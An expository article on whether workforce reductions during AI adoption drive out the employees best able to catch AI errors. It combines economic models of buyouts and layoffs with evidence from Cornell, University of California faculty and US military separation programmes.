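# Adverse Selection in Workforce Reductions When Organizations Automate with AI

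## The question and the ways people leave

Organizations reduce their staff by paying people to leave, dismissing them, or not replacing those who leave. With any of these methods, the people who leave are seldom a random sample of the staff, and economists and management researchers have long asked whether employers lose their better workers. When the employer is also handing work to an AI system, a second question is whether the people who remain can notice when the system is wrong.

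In an invented but ordinary case, an insurer's claims department employs forty handlers and buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends whether to pay. The department then offers nine months' salary to anyone who agrees to leave by the end of the quarter. Six people accept, including a woman who has handled household claims there for nineteen years. She knows that a regional broker once sold several thousand of the company's policies with an extra clause covering slow leaks. The clause is recorded in a separate archive that the system does not read. After she leaves, the system recommends refusing every slow-leak claim on those policies. The refusals look right because the standard policy excludes slow leaks, so her former colleagues approve them, and most claimants accept the decision. Files close faster than before, and the department's monthly figures show no sign of a problem.

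An economist would ask whether the department suffered *adverse selection*, meaning that the people who left were worth more to the employer, on average, than those who stayed. This is a familiar worry in public-sector reform. According to PPIAF's *Labor Toolkit*, a guide for governments bringing private investors into railways, water companies and other infrastructure, offering everyone severance on equal terms usually attracts the most capable employees, who can easily find work elsewhere. *Efficient public sector downsizing* (Rama, 1997) argues that when an employer cannot observe individual productivity, as in government administration, paying for voluntary exits draws out the best workers and keeps the worst.

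The definition concerns an average, so if the other five leavers were the weakest handlers, the department had no adverse selection, even though it lost the one person who would have caught the refusals. Most studies of leavers report averages, so they can miss such a loss.

Labour economists also use the term in a nearly opposite sense. In *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market*, Greenwald (1986) reasoned that employers know their own workers better than rival firms do and concentrate on keeping the good ones. People who change jobs are then disproportionately the less able, which hurts their next employer. Evidence for this version is thin. If it were right, workers' pay should grow more slowly after a change of job than after a period without one, but *A Test of Adverse Selection in the Market for Experienced Workers* found little or no sign of that, and most estimates pointed the other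 way. Greenwald's reasoning still bears on workforce reductions. Ordinary turnover might not strip a firm of its best people because the firm tries to keep them, but in a buyout open to everyone, the firm stops trying and pays them to leave on the same terms as the rest.

### Who decides who goes

In a *buyout*, the employer offers to pay employees who agree to leave. Microsoft offered one to as many as 60,000 people in October 2026 (John, 2026, *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*), and Google soon extended its own to five countries (Mion, 2026, *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries*). An *early-retirement offer* is a buyout open only for a short period and only to employees above a set age or length of service. Each employee weighs staying against an *outside option*, the best that person could get by leaving, whether another job or retirement.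 In Marketplace's *What are the advantages to buyouts versus layoffs?* (2026), Anthony Nyberg, a management professor at the University of South Carolina, said buyouts are risky for the employer because it gives up some control over who leaves, and people who can find something else to do may be more inclined to accept.

Employers can take back some of that control by restricting eligibility or turning down individual volunteers. Under the rules in the US Office of Personnel Management's *Voluntary Separation Incentive Payments*, federal agencies may pay up to $25,000 to volunteers who hold surplus positions or whose skills the agency no longer needs. Nita Chhinzer, now a professor at the University of Guelph, told Marketplace that she volunteered in round after round as a telecommunications employee in the late 1990s, and that the company let her go only when four people remained in a section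 that had held 160. But PPIAF notes that managers have to be prepared to refuse their best workers, who may then complain of unfair treatment.

In a *layoff*, the employer dismisses people for business reasons and decides who goes, so in principle it can keep the people it values most. An employment lawyer told Fortune (2026) that layoffs can require an evaluation of each employee's skills and performance, to limit the risk of a lawsuit. The employer's selection is therefore only as good as those evaluations. The employer has less choice when a law or a union agreement requires the newest hires to go first, and none when a whole plant closes. *Layoffs and Lemons* (1989) used that contrast to model how other employers judge people who have lost their jobs. In the model, other employers take a layoff as a sign of low ability if the firm could choose whom to lay off, but have no reason to do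 so after a plant closing.

A *post-layoff resignation* is the voluntary departure of someone the employer kept when it laid others off. The employer usually wanted that person to stay. Nyberg thinks layoffs are more likely than buyouts to lead to later, unintended departures among higher performers. An employer that chose well whom to lay off can still lose good people a few months later.

An employer can shrink its workforce more quietly by not replacing people who retire, move away or change jobs. These employees leave for their own reasons and the employer decides only what to do with the empty posts, so the cuts fall where turnover is high.

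An organization may try several of these methods within a few months. According to Government Executive (1993), a US military command with 89,000 civilian staff began with a hiring freeze and other measures, found that they were not enough, and asked for permission to lay off 6,400 people. Defense Secretary Les Aspin refused and told its managers to rely on a new programme of buyouts worth up to $25,000. The command still had to shed staff, but Aspin's decision moved much of the choice of who would leave from the managers to the employees.

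### What a leaver takes away

The claims handler's *general skill* was her ability to read a policy, question a claimant and judge a loss report, and it is worth about as much to any other insurer. Her *firm-specific knowledge* covered this company's systems, customers and history, including the broker's clause, and is worth little anywhere else. Some of what she knew was also *tacit knowledge*, know-how that its holder has not written down and may be unable to. She could have told a colleague about the clause if anyone had asked, but she would have found it much harder to explain why a run of refusals from one district looked odd to her. She was also ready to speak up, which here would have meant telling a manager who had just bought an expensive system that it was getting something wrong.

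PPIAF describes a Chilean railway case that shows how much an employer may miss experienced workers. The investor Unirail paid $31 million for 51 percent of Fepasa, a privatized line, and needed about 400 of the 2,200 available workers from the state railway. It most wanted the older drivers and electricians, who had more than 25 years of service. But the state was paying people with that length of service a monthly benefit on condition that they did not work for the state railway or for companies like Fepasa that had taken over parts of it. They stayed away, and Fepasa began operations without them. The account comes partly from Unirail, which had an interest in blaming the benefit rules, and it includes no measure of what the missing staff would have added. It does show that workers' outside option can be a pension rather than another job, in which case having knowledge that no other employer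 will pay for does little to keep them.

A performance rating probably would not have shown the insurer what it was about to lose. A rating reflects what a supervisor sees and what the department counts, and claims departments count closed files. That count captures general skill, but knowledge of an old clause matters only when an unusual claim arrives, and no one records the mistake it prevents. If the nineteen-year handler spent an hour a day answering colleagues' questions, she improved their numbers at the expense of her own. Speaking up can hurt a rating even more, because it delays work and annoys the person who writes the review. So she may well have had middling ratings, and an employer that avoided buyouts for fear of adverse selection and laid people off by rating instead could have chosen to dismiss her.

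### Three links

The claims department is only a story. Before anyone can say that it describes what tends to happen when organizations automate and cut staff, the evidence has to establish three things:

1. Valuable people leave first.
2. Those people are the ones who detect AI errors.
3. Losing them lets more errors through.

*Error detection* here means noticing that an AI output is wrong before it does harm. The main obstacle is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

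Any of these links can fail even if the others hold. Valuable people may not leave first, since a layoff based on sound evaluations may remove the weaker staff, and a buyout may appeal mostly to people tired of the job. If valuable people do leave first, they may not be the ones who detect errors. The handler with the best outside offers may be the fastest in the department rather than the most suspicious, and an expert who has seen the system get five hundred files right may check the next one less carefully than a nervous newcomer would. A department can also lose its best error detectors without letting more errors through, if auditors recheck a share of the files, if claimants appeal, or if the system rarely makes the kind of mistake those people would have caught. Finally, the error detectors may never have had the time or authority to overrule the system, in which case their leaving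 changes little.

The links also have to hold for the same people. Suppose one study shows that highly paid staff take buyouts, and an experiment shows that people who know the local rules catch more AI errors. The study is mostly about general skill, since that is what other employers pay for, while the experiment is about firm-specific knowledge. Together they do not show that the people who catch errors leave first. Those people may even be less likely to leave, because knowledge that is worth little elsewhere does not bring them better offers.

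### Why the evidence is hard to gather

Employers rarely observe what each worker contributes, and outside researchers see even less. PPIAF warns that written records miss many of the traits that matter. Tests can also mislead. Before privatization, some Sri Lankan enterprises held exams to separate stronger workers from weaker ones, and the workers who wanted to leave with the severance package did very badly. It is unclear whether they did so on purpose, but if wanting to leave affected their scores, the scores can't show whether abler workers were more likely to leave.

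Researchers often fall back on *relative pay*, a person's pay compared with what similar people in similar jobs earn, as a stand-in for productivity. *Adverse Selection and Incentives in an Early Retirement Program*, a study of Cornell University, found that employees were more likely to enrol if they earned less than their job titles and personal characteristics would predict. The study took this as a sign that the most productive employees had not, on average, accepted the offer. As it acknowledges, that inference depends on pay following productivity. Where annual reviews set pay, relative pay also misses whatever the reviews overlook, so a study of this design would have counted the claims handler, with her middling ratings, as a minor loss.

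The categories in official statistics don't match the distinctions that matter here. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* for its US survey of job openings and turnover defines quits as voluntary departures other than retirements and transfers, which it puts under "other separations" along with deaths and disability. It groups layoffs with firings for cause. A federal employee who takes a buyout may resign or retire, so two colleagues who accept the same offer can be counted in different categories. A resignation that follows layoffs is counted like any other quit. The bureau treats a job as open only while the employer is actively recruiting from outside, so a vacancy drops out of the count once the employer stops trying to fill it. Data sets that follow workers from one employer to the next often show only that a job ended, not why.

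Employers' explanations are a weak guide to AI's role in job cuts. An *AI-attributed cut* is a job cut for which the employer gives AI as a reason, whether or not AI does the work. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres may truthfully cite AI, even though no AI system has taken over the leavers' tasks or produced new outputs for anyone to check.

Errors are the hardest thing to count, because an undetected error leaves no record. Organizations usually rely on a log of the errors that staff report, which depends on the people whose departure is in question. Suppose the claims handler had stayed for the system's first year, reported thirty wrong refusals, and then left. The second year's log would be thirty entries shorter, and a manager comparing the two would conclude that the system had improved. To estimate the true error rate, an organization has to recheck a sample of decisions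 by hand, including unquestioned ones, or plant a known number of errors and count how many the staff catch.

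## What economic theory predicts about who leaves first

In economic models, an employee accepts a buyout if the payment plus the outside option is worth more than staying. The employer sets the payment, so who leaves depends on what each employee could get elsewhere and what they would give up by going, which can differ a great deal even between colleagues on identical salaries.

### The exit rule with numbers

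In a hypothetical department, everyone earns 100 a year and looks two years ahead, so staying is worth 200. The employer offers 50 to anyone who leaves now.

A has strong general skills and could start elsewhere immediately at 110 a year. Leaving would give A 220 in pay over two years plus the payment of 50, for a total of 270, so A leaves. B could earn 90 a year, but only after searching for six months. The remaining eighteen months would bring B 135 in pay, or 185 with the payment, so B stays. C's value to the department lies mostly in firm-specific knowledge, so C could expect only 70 a year after the same search. C would receive 105 in pay, or 155 with the payment, and also stays.

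C's answer changes close to retirement. If C would rather stop working than look for another job, and values free time at 80 a year, leaving is worth 160 plus 50, or 210, so C accepts. The older Chilean railway workers faced a similar choice.

The size of the payment also affects who leaves. B would accept anything above 65, and C in mid-career anything above 95. A would gain by leaving even without a payment, so the employer may be spending 50 on a departure that would have happened anyway. As the payment rises, people with worse outside offers also accept it. This is compatible with PPIAF's view that overpaying for severance adds to adverse selection, because in a large department a higher payment increases the number of able people who leave, even as the average ability of those leaving falls.

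Now suppose the staff also believe that anyone who turns down the offer faces a 30 percent risk of immediate dismissal without payment. For B, staying becomes a 70 percent chance of 200 and a 30 percent chance of 135, which is worth 180.5. Leaving is still worth 185, so B now leaves.

| Employee | Leaving with the buyout | Staying, no threat | Choice | Staying, 30% risk of dismissal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
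| A | 270 | 200 | leaves | 206 | leaves |
| B | 185 | 200 | stays | 180.5 | leaves |
| C, mid-career | 155 | 200 | stays | 171.5 | stays |
| C, close to retirement | 210 | 200 | leaves | 188 | leaves |

Let *P* be the payment, *S* the value of a secure job, *O* the outside option and *q* the risk of dismissal without payment. The employee accepts when *P* > (1 − *q*)(*S* − *O*). *S* − *O* is what the employee would lose by leaving a secure job without payment, and the risk of dismissal reduces that loss in proportion. B accepts once the risk passes 23 percent, and C, who is in mid-career, once it passes 47 percent. The threat of dismissal therefore leads people without good outside offers to leave too, which makes the leavers more like the staff as a whole. At Cornell, for instance, recent layoffs raised take-up of the university's early-retirement offer. The threat works only because dismissal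 pays less than the buyout. If people dismissed later also received 50, the threat would give B no reason to accept.

### When the best workers have the best offers

A worker's departure is adverse selection only if the worker is worth more to the department than the colleagues who stay, and leaves because the department pays them all the same. *Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages* (Weiss, 1980) models this situation by assuming that pay is not proportionate to productivity, but that the lowest wage a person will accept rises with productivity. An employer that lowers wages then attracts weaker applicants and loses its stronger staff, so it may leave wages alone even when people are queuing to work for less. It may also hire and fire at the same time.

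Weiss opens with a case from 1975, when the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory, announced that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff. The workers voted to take a 10 percent pay cut instead. Management refused, arguing that with lower wages "the best workers would quit." For example, someone who earns 100 and could immediately get 95 elsewhere would stay at current pay but leave if pay fell to 90. Because the cut never happened, no one knows whether the laboratory's best workers would have quit.

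Rama makes a similar prediction for government offices, because hard-working employees lose less by leaving. A secure job that demands little effort is worth most to people who want to make little effort. Public pay scales strengthen the effect, since they tend to pay professionals less than private firms would and junior staff more. Governments usually set severance as a multiple of final salary, so the largest sums go to the people who would lose least by leaving, even though surplus staff are more common in junior jobs. The argument fits a ministry better than an insurer that reviews pay every year and can dismiss people. Able employees have less reason to leave first when each person's pay is close to what they could earn elsewhere.

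Neither argument accounts for firm-specific knowledge. If the employees with the most general skill also have the most of this knowledge, the employer loses both in a buyout. If people gain this knowledge over long service while their market value falls, the more marketable staff take the buyout and the more knowledgeable ones stay until they near retirement. We can't tell from theory which pattern is more common.

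### Why good people might wait

Baghai, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Talent in Distressed Firms*, conclude that theory alone cannot predict whether the most talented employees leave first when a firm is heading for bankruptcy. Strong demand for their skills makes leaving easy, but it also makes staying less risky, because they would spend less time unemployed and take a smaller pay cut if the firm failed. They may also hold senior posts that let them judge how serious the trouble is, while others rely on rumour.

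The illustration gives the same result if the employer makes no offer and staff face the 30 percent risk of dismissal. The risk costs A nothing, because A would move straight into a better-paid job. It costs B 19.5 on average, so B has more reason to start looking for another job early. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Screening Device*, a theoretical paper on hiring, relies on the related idea that more productive workers are more willing to risk unemployment. That willingness could lead A to resign without another job lined up, or to stay in a shrinking firm without worrying.

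Reputation gives workers a reason to leave early. Baghai and colleagues quote a staffing executive who warned that outside companies expect the best people to leave first and assume the last to leave are mediocre. If other employers think this way, A's offers get worse the longer A waits.

A buyout also has a deadline, and anyone who misses it forfeits the payment. Employees therefore have less reason to wait than they do when considering resignation after a layoff, when no deadline applies. They have somewhat more reason to wait if they expect a better buyout offer next year.

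### What a layoff reveals

The prediction reverses when the employer chooses who goes. In *Layoffs and Lemons*, Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz use a two-period model. A worker's output equals his or her ability, plus a fixed amount *s* in the second period if the worker stays with the same employer. This amount can represent firm-specific knowledge or the costs of moving, hiring or firing. The current employer learns each worker's ability from first-period output, while other employers see only whom it keeps.

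When an employer keeps a worker, other employers infer that the worker is able, so they bid up the wages of everyone who remains. At those wages, the least able workers are no longer worth employing, and the employer lays them off. It cannot keep them at lower pay, because it would then want to pay its able workers that little too, and rivals would bid wages up again. Other employers infer that the laid-off workers are less able and offer them low wages. Gibbons and Katz found this pattern in the later earnings of American white-collar workers.

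The model allows a range of cutoffs below which the employer lays people off. At the highest one, written *η\**, what the marginal worker produces by staying equals the average ability of everyone the employer keeps:

*η\** + *s* = E(*η* | *η* ≥ *η\**)

Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The cutoff can be as high as 60 if *s* is 20, but no higher than 20 if *s* is 40. Firm-specific knowledge therefore protects people from layoffs in the model, but only because everyone has the same *s* and the employer observes output perfectly. In real firms, *s* varies between people and employers observe output imperfectly, so they could still lay off someone like the claims handler, whose *s* was large but unmeasured.

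Greenwald's reasoning also explains why some able people may stay. Employers suspicious of job changers hire them only at low wages, so even a very able employee has a poor outside option. If this suspicion cut A's outside offer from 110 to 70, A would turn down the buyout, because leaving would yield 190 and staying 200. This effect is probably weaker in a large, well-publicized buyout, because a rival who knows that thousands of people received the same buyout offer has little reason to think the employer wanted to be rid of this particular applicant.

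### Leaving because the work has got worse

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives a reason for leaving that doesn't depend on better offers. People dissatisfied with an organization can either leave or complain, which Hirschman called exit and voice. A price rise drives away customers who barely thought the product worth buying, but a drop in quality may first drive away those who cared most about quality, because they notice the decline and mind it more. They would also have complained most forcefully, so the organization loses its best critics early. Hirschman developed the idea partly from Nigeria's railways, which failed to improve even though shippers could switch to trucks, because the switch took away the customers who would have pressed hardest for better service.

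Handlers who take pride in getting claims right find the job worse when everyone approves an AI system's doubtful refusals. Suppose the job is otherwise worth 100 a year to each of two handlers, and both could immediately earn 85 a year elsewhere. Over two years, a handler who doesn't mind the refusals stays, because staying is worth 200 and leaving is worth 170. The other handler minds them enough that the job is worth 20 a year less, which reduces the value of staying to 160, so this handler leaves even without a buyout. The handler who leaves is also more likely to have been reading the files closely.

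This is the most direct theoretical reason to expect the people who detect errors to leave first, and it applies even to people whose knowledge has no market value. But Hirschman also emphasized loyalty to an organization, which delays exit. Someone who cares about the work may stay and argue for as long as a manager seems willing to listen. A person can also be good at spotting errors without being much upset by them.

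### Offers designed to keep the right people

An employer can limit adverse selection by deciding who may accept a severance offer. Rama describes two attempts to cut staff at the Central Bank of Ecuador, which had 5,800 employees in the early 1990s. Management's crude estimate was that the bank needed half of them. In 1992 it offered severance to everyone below the minimum retirement age, with packages worth up to 30 times annual national income per head. Employees thought the terms were too generous to last and rushed to apply. About 1,400 left, work effort dropped, and the bank's chairman lost his job.

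In 1994 the bank sorted its staff into three groups. It refused severance to those it most needed to keep and let a middle group choose whether to take it. The third group was clearly surplus, but the law protected them from dismissal, so the bank told them that new laws would soon end that protection and that the next offer would be much smaller. All of them agreed to go. The second round also removed 1,400 people, for packages worth no more than 10 years of national income per head. Rama reports no measure of the leavers' ability in either round, and the bank changed the payment, the eligibility rules and the threat at the same time, so the result cannot be attributed to the exclusions alone.

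Restricting an offer to certain grades or units is cruder. According to PPIAF, the strongest opposition in Sri Lanka came from skilled workers outside the targeted grades, who could easily find other jobs and wanted the windfall. The authorities then opened the offer to everyone. Even where they had limited it to a targeted grade, the better workers in that grade tended to leave. Managers can also abuse such rules by transferring favoured people into an eligible unit. A veto over individual volunteers avoids these problems, provided managers know whom to refuse.

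When employers lack information about their workers, economists have proposed letting employees sort themselves. Jeon and Laffont (1999), in *The Efficient Mechanism for Downsizing the Public Sector*, analysed a menu in which each item pairs a sum of money with a probability of keeping the public job. The key variable is each worker's full cost, which is the cost to that person of doing the public job plus what he or she would get in the private sector.

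This kind of menu cannot always give strong workers better odds of staying than weak ones. In an invented example, a strong worker could earn 110 elsewhere and needs another 10 to make up for the effort of the current job, so would stay for 120. A weak worker could earn only 70 elsewhere but finds the job harder and needs another 30, so would stay for 100. Any extra money that persuades the strong worker to choose better odds of staying will also persuade the weak worker, so no such menu can give the strong worker the better odds. If outside employers offered the weak worker 95, the weak worker would need 125 to stay, and the menu could do so. The menu works when outside employers value able workers only slightly more than others, and fails when they value them much more, which is when adverse selection is worst.

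Rama suggests adding an option that attracts only able employees. Employees could give up permanent tenure for a better-paid fixed-term contract. Suppose the contract pays 140 a year for two years, with a review after the first. A expects to pass and earn 280, which is more than the 270 from the buyout. A weak colleague expects to fail, and could then earn 60 a year after a six-month search. For that person the contract is worth 170, less than the 200 from staying. The employer keeps A without having to identify A as able, but the weak colleague also stays, and would need a payment above 110 to leave. If the employer offered everyone that much, A would take it too unless the contract paid more than 165 a year.

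A badly designed offer may lead to rehiring later, as Jeon and Laffont (2006) note in summarizing earlier work. Rama cites a small cross-country sample in which 40 percent of public-sector cuts led to some rehiring and 20 percent to a great deal. Rehiring shows that the employer let the wrong people go, whoever chose them, but employers don't rehire to make up for losses they never noticed.

Another of Rama's proposals conflicts with the need to keep local knowledge. He recommends matching each payment to the person's expected loss from leaving, predicted from education, length of service and similar facts, and reports that this could cut the total cost by 20 percent or more. Losses tend to be larger for people with long service and less schooling, so the scheme pays most to people like C. That makes sense if C's job is surplus, but if C is the only one who remembers how an old policy works,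 an employer trying to keep general skill ends up paying extra to lose firm-specific knowledge.

### When the employer picks which position to automate

An employer may also decide which position in a workflow to give to an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work in sequence. Each person can see whether the one before made an effort, while the employer sees only whether the project succeeded and pays a bonus if it did. If one person shirks, everyone after them sees unfinished work and shirks too. Fear of this domino effect makes people willing to work for smaller bonuses.

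In an example with three workers who act in sequence, each one who shirks halves the chance of success. If effort costs each worker *c*, the employer has to promise the first a bonus of 1.14*c*, the second 1.33*c* and the third 2*c*. No one comes after the third worker to react to his shirking, so he is the most tempted to shirk and needs the largest bonus.

In the model, the AI always completes its task as well as a person would. Replacing a worker saves the employer a bonus, but it also stops shirking from spreading down the line, because whoever follows the AI sees finished work and keeps working. Shirking earlier in the line then does less damage, so the employer has to pay the workers there more to prevent it. Workers who are not replaced also have more reason to suspect that the AI comes later in the line, which makes shirking more tempting.

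Cheng and colleagues show that in a team of three the employer should never replace the middle worker, who both watches a colleague and is watched by one. It should choose at random which of the other two to replace in each project, rather than replace either permanently, and should choose the last worker more often. In the halving example, the AI takes the last position in 55 percent of projects and the first in 45 percent, and the middle worker's bonus rises from 1.33*c* to 1.63*c*. The employer would prefer an AI that could shirk as people do, since that would preserve the threat that one worker's shirking leads the next to shirk.

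The model is a useful warning against automating the best-paid job simply because it saves the most. But it is about effort, and its AI makes no mistakes. Its workers are also identical apart from their place in the line, so it can't represent a person who knows something the others don't. In many offices, the last person in the sequence checks the work before it goes to a customer. In the model, that position is the most likely to go to the AI, for reasons unrelated to checking.

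### Why it matters which checker leaves

The effect of cutting one post can depend heavily on who leaves. In another invented example, three people check every output of an AI system. One catches an error with probability 0.8, and the other two with probability 0.2 each. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all three and reaches customers with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8 percent. If one of the weak checkers leaves, that probability rises to 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. If the strong checker leaves, it rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

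The exit rule alone doesn't reveal which case is likelier, since the strong checker could resemble either A or C.

The arithmetic changes if the checkers' misses are correlated. Suppose the weak checkers catch only errors that the strong one also catches. Then 20 percent of errors get past all three. Losing a weak checker doesn't change that share, but losing the strong one raises it to between 60 and 80 percent, depending on how many of the same errors the two weak checkers catch. Automation bias could produce this pattern, because all three people read the same confident recommendation before they look at the file and so miss the same plausible errors.

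Checkers can also catch errors that their colleagues miss. Suppose a team has one strong checker and two weak ones who would score the same if tested individually. One weak checker catches exactly the 20 percent of errors that the strong checker misses, perhaps because that person remembers an old policy clause. The other catches only errors that the strong checker would have found anyway. Together the three let no errors through. If the checker who remembers the clause leaves, 20 percent of errors reach customers, whereas losing the other weak checker lets none through.

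## Records of buyouts and early-retirement offers

Personnel files list everyone who received a buyout offer and everyone who accepted it, so they can help show whether the first people to accept have better jobs waiting or are close to retirement. But the files contain far more about age and length of service than about ability. Researchers have had to estimate ability from pay, publications, test scores or speed of promotion, each of which is an incomplete measure.

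### Cornell's offer to its staff

Cornell University faced large deficits after the 2008 financial crisis and offered early retirement in the hope of reducing layoffs. *Adverse Selection and Incentives in an Early Retirement Program* reports that anyone who accepted received a year's salary in cash and another 30 percent of salary in a retirement account. Staff had to be at least 55, with ten years of service, and could apply only during March 2009. Cornell excluded tenure-track faculty, senior administrators who reported to the president, and people who drew a quarter or more of their pay from research grants. It accepted every eligible applicant.

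Kenneth Whelan, Ronald Ehrenberg, Kevin Hallock and Ronald Seeber analysed 1,073 eligible staff in non-union jobs. About a third accepted the offer. On average, those who accepted were two years older than those who declined and had worked at Cornell for 26 years. Their combined service came to about 9,000 years.

The researchers predicted each person's salary from the pay band, the type of job, the part of the university, years of service, time in the current job and whether the job was full-time. They defined relative pay as actual salary minus this prediction. One standard deviation of relative pay was about 17 percent of salary, and someone whose relative pay was that much lower was about 3 percentage points more likely to accept the offer.

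This is a weak tendency. Of the staff who earned less than their jobs and service would predict, 37 percent accepted Cornell's offer, which works out to 205 people, but 28 percent of those who earned at least as much as predicted still accepted, or 147 people.

The researchers used Cornell's layoffs to test whether low relative pay indicates low productivity. If managers lay off the people they value least, and if pay follows value, laid-off staff should have low relative pay. The 177 non-union staff the university laid off between January 2005 and March 2009 averaged 0.29 standard deviations below predicted pay, while staff eligible for the buyout averaged 0.05 above it. The gap was widest in reorganizations, where managers probably had the freest choice, and narrower where a unit had run out of money or work. A rough calculation from the study's estimates puts the average buyout taker only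 about a tenth of a standard deviation below the average eligible employee. By this measure, the layoffs selected for low relative pay about three times as strongly as the buyout did.

A second check, reported in a footnote, gave less support to the idea that lower-paid staff accept buyouts because they are less productive. About 16 percent of the eligible staff, some 200 people, worked under union contracts that gave no merit raises, so their relative pay should be a poor measure of their productivity. If the idea is right, low pay should not predict acceptance in this group. The estimate for union staff was not statistically different from zero, but it had the same sign as the estimate for non-union staff and was larger. With so few people, the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that there was no link. The authors conceded that the result somewhat reduced their confidence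 in relative pay as a measure of productivity. Some lower-paid staff may accept because they feel, perhaps correctly, that the university undervalues them.

The evidence on layoffs and take-up is firmer. Eligible staff were about 9 percentage points more likely to accept an offer if their college or administrative unit had laid off five more people a year per 1,000 employees. Take-up was also higher where budgets had been cut, but this association shrank by about half once the researchers controlled for layoffs, so staff seem to have paid more attention to layoffs than to budgets. Excluding one school with unusually many layoffs and unusually high take-up barely changed the size of the layoff estimate. The researchers also tested whether lower-paid staff responded more strongly to layoffs but could not establish that they did.

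### Professors at the University of California

In the first half of the 1990s, California cut its funding of the University of California by more than 20 percent. The university's pension fund was well funded, but the law prevented the university from spending pension money on operating costs. So three times in three years, it offered tenured professors larger pensions if they gave up their posts, which moved their income from the operating budget to the pension fund. Pencavel's *Faculty Retirement Incentives by Colleges and Universities* (2004) describes the terms, and the UC Academic Senate's *Notice* gives the numbers who accepted.

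| Leaving date | Age plus years of service required | Average increase in pension | Professors who accepted | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | 80 | 19% | 675 | 33% |
| January 1993 | 78 | 19% | 371 | 18% |
| July 1994 | 73 | 46% | 938 | 34% |

Altogether 1,984 professors left, which was 40 percent of those eligible and more than a fifth of the regular faculty.

The university had trouble predicting how many employees would leave. One of its planning documents for the second offer treated 20 percent take-up as the worst case, and actual take-up was 18 percent. Almost two-thirds of the people eligible for the second offer had already refused the first, and Pencavel found them less likely to accept than newly eligible colleagues. Others may have been waiting for better terms, which they got in 1994. In *The Response of Employees to Severance Incentives*, Pencavel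 (2001) estimated that a 10 percent larger benefit raised the chance of leaving by 7 to 8 percent.

Researchers had better measures of quality here than at Cornell. Pencavel compared professors of similar age, service, discipline and campus who faced similar incentives, and found that those who were better paid were less likely to accept the offer. Kim (2003), in *The Impact of Research Productivity on Early Retirement of University Professors*, counted published papers and found that professors who had published less than their peers in the three years before an offer were more likely to leave. So were those whose output had fallen furthest below their own 15-year average.

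*Early Retirement Incentives and Employee Performance in a Restructuring Organization* (Park and Kim, 1996), an earlier analysis of one of the offers, found that recent publications were associated with staying, but that career publications had no significant relationship with retirement. Park and Kim attributed part of the link with recent publications to the university's promotion system, which rewards people who keep publishing. Active researchers could expect further raises, so they would give up more pay by leaving. *早期退職의 決定要因에 관한 硏究* (1997), a study of several thousand faculty who received three successive offers, found that those with poorer health, lower salaries and lower recent productivity were more likely to accept. Poor health may also contribute to the link between publishing and staying, since it may lead people both to publish less and to retire early.

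So the professors who accepted were more likely to be slowing down, but they had not necessarily been weaker scholars. All these comparisons hold age constant or compare professors with their peers, which is the right way to find out whether an offer attracts less able people, but they don't measure what a department lost. Many of the professors who left were senior. Full professors move up through a series of salary steps, and according to the UC Academic Senate article, which adapts a chapter by the university administrator Ellen Switkes, only those with a high level of scholarly output are likely to pass step 5. In the third offer, take-up was about 40 percent at the two highest levels, compared with 23 to 27 percent at the four lowest. Most of that difference is probably because the professors at the top were older. But at steps 6 and 7, just past the barrier, take-up was slightly lower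 than at step 5, even though the professors there might be substantially older.

Few of the leavers seem to have had better jobs waiting. An informal count soon afterwards found very few who had taken regular full-time posts at other universities. Take-up in California was lower in computer science, biology and health science, where outside employers were most likely to be hiring, and highest in the humanities. Pencavel repeats a story he could not confirm about roughly the opposite pattern at a Canadian university, which made all its faculty the same offer and lost every eligible computer scientist but no one from classics or philosophy.

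Opinions on the outcome differ. Switkes, who worked in the university president's office while it was making the offers, judged the academic programmes at least as good by 2001 as in 1990, but acknowledged reports that the first round had seriously affected engineering and physics. The Harvard Crimson (1995) wrote that the plan "worked too well" and that most people called it unsuccessful. Pencavel thought the university must have taught and researched less effectively during those years and afterwards, but knew of no study that had tried to measure the loss.

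### Soldiers and separation payments

Professors in their sixties can retire when they leave, but most soldiers who leave in mid-career need another job. The soldiers' decisions are therefore a better test of whether good outside offers draw the most capable people away.

The US Department of Defense cut its active force from 2.2 million people in 1987 to 1.6 million in 1997. From 1992 to 1995 it offered payments to leave to mid-career personnel who had served more than six years but could not yet draw a military pension. Asch and Warner (2001), in *An Examination of the Effects of Voluntary Separation Incentives*, give the example of a sergeant with ten years of service who could choose between $25,742 at once and $4,290 a year for 20 years. Each service decided which combinations of occupation, rank and length of service qualified.

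Asch and Warner studied enlisted soldiers in the Army. They classed soldiers as high-quality if they had a high-school diploma and had scored in the top half on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which recruits take before they join. Soldiers without a diploma were 19 percent more likely to accept the offer than those with one, and soldiers in the bottom half on the test were 6 percent more likely to accept than those in the top half. Each additional year a soldier had spent at the same rank, a sign of slow promotion, raised the likelihood by 8 percent.

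To estimate how many departures the payments caused, the study compared eligible with ineligible soldiers in 1992, then subtracted the difference between similarly defined groups in 1989, before the programme existed. The payments raised the chance of leaving by 10 percentage points among high-quality soldiers and by nearly 16 among other soldiers. About half of those who took the money would have left without it.

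The Army was also tightening its rules on how long a soldier could stay without promotion, and soldiers knew that layoffs might follow if too few people volunteered to leave. Soldiers who were slower to win promotion had the most to fear from both, so the payments may have attracted weaker soldiers because of these threats. Asch and Warner tried to separate the effect of the money from that of the threats, but could not be certain that they had succeeded.

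The Navy told its people that they could refuse the offer without risking dismissal, while the Air Force told its people that refusing would put them at risk. Asch and Warner summarize an early version of a study of both services by Stephen Mehay and Paul Hogan, which found that lower-quality personnel were generally more likely to accept, but that only one taker in twelve had left because of the money. The published version, *The Effect of Separation Bonuses on Voluntary Quits* (Mehay and Hogan, 1998), found a modest effect overall and a much larger one in occupations where people faced layoffs. As at Cornell, people were more willing to take the money when their jobs looked unsafe.

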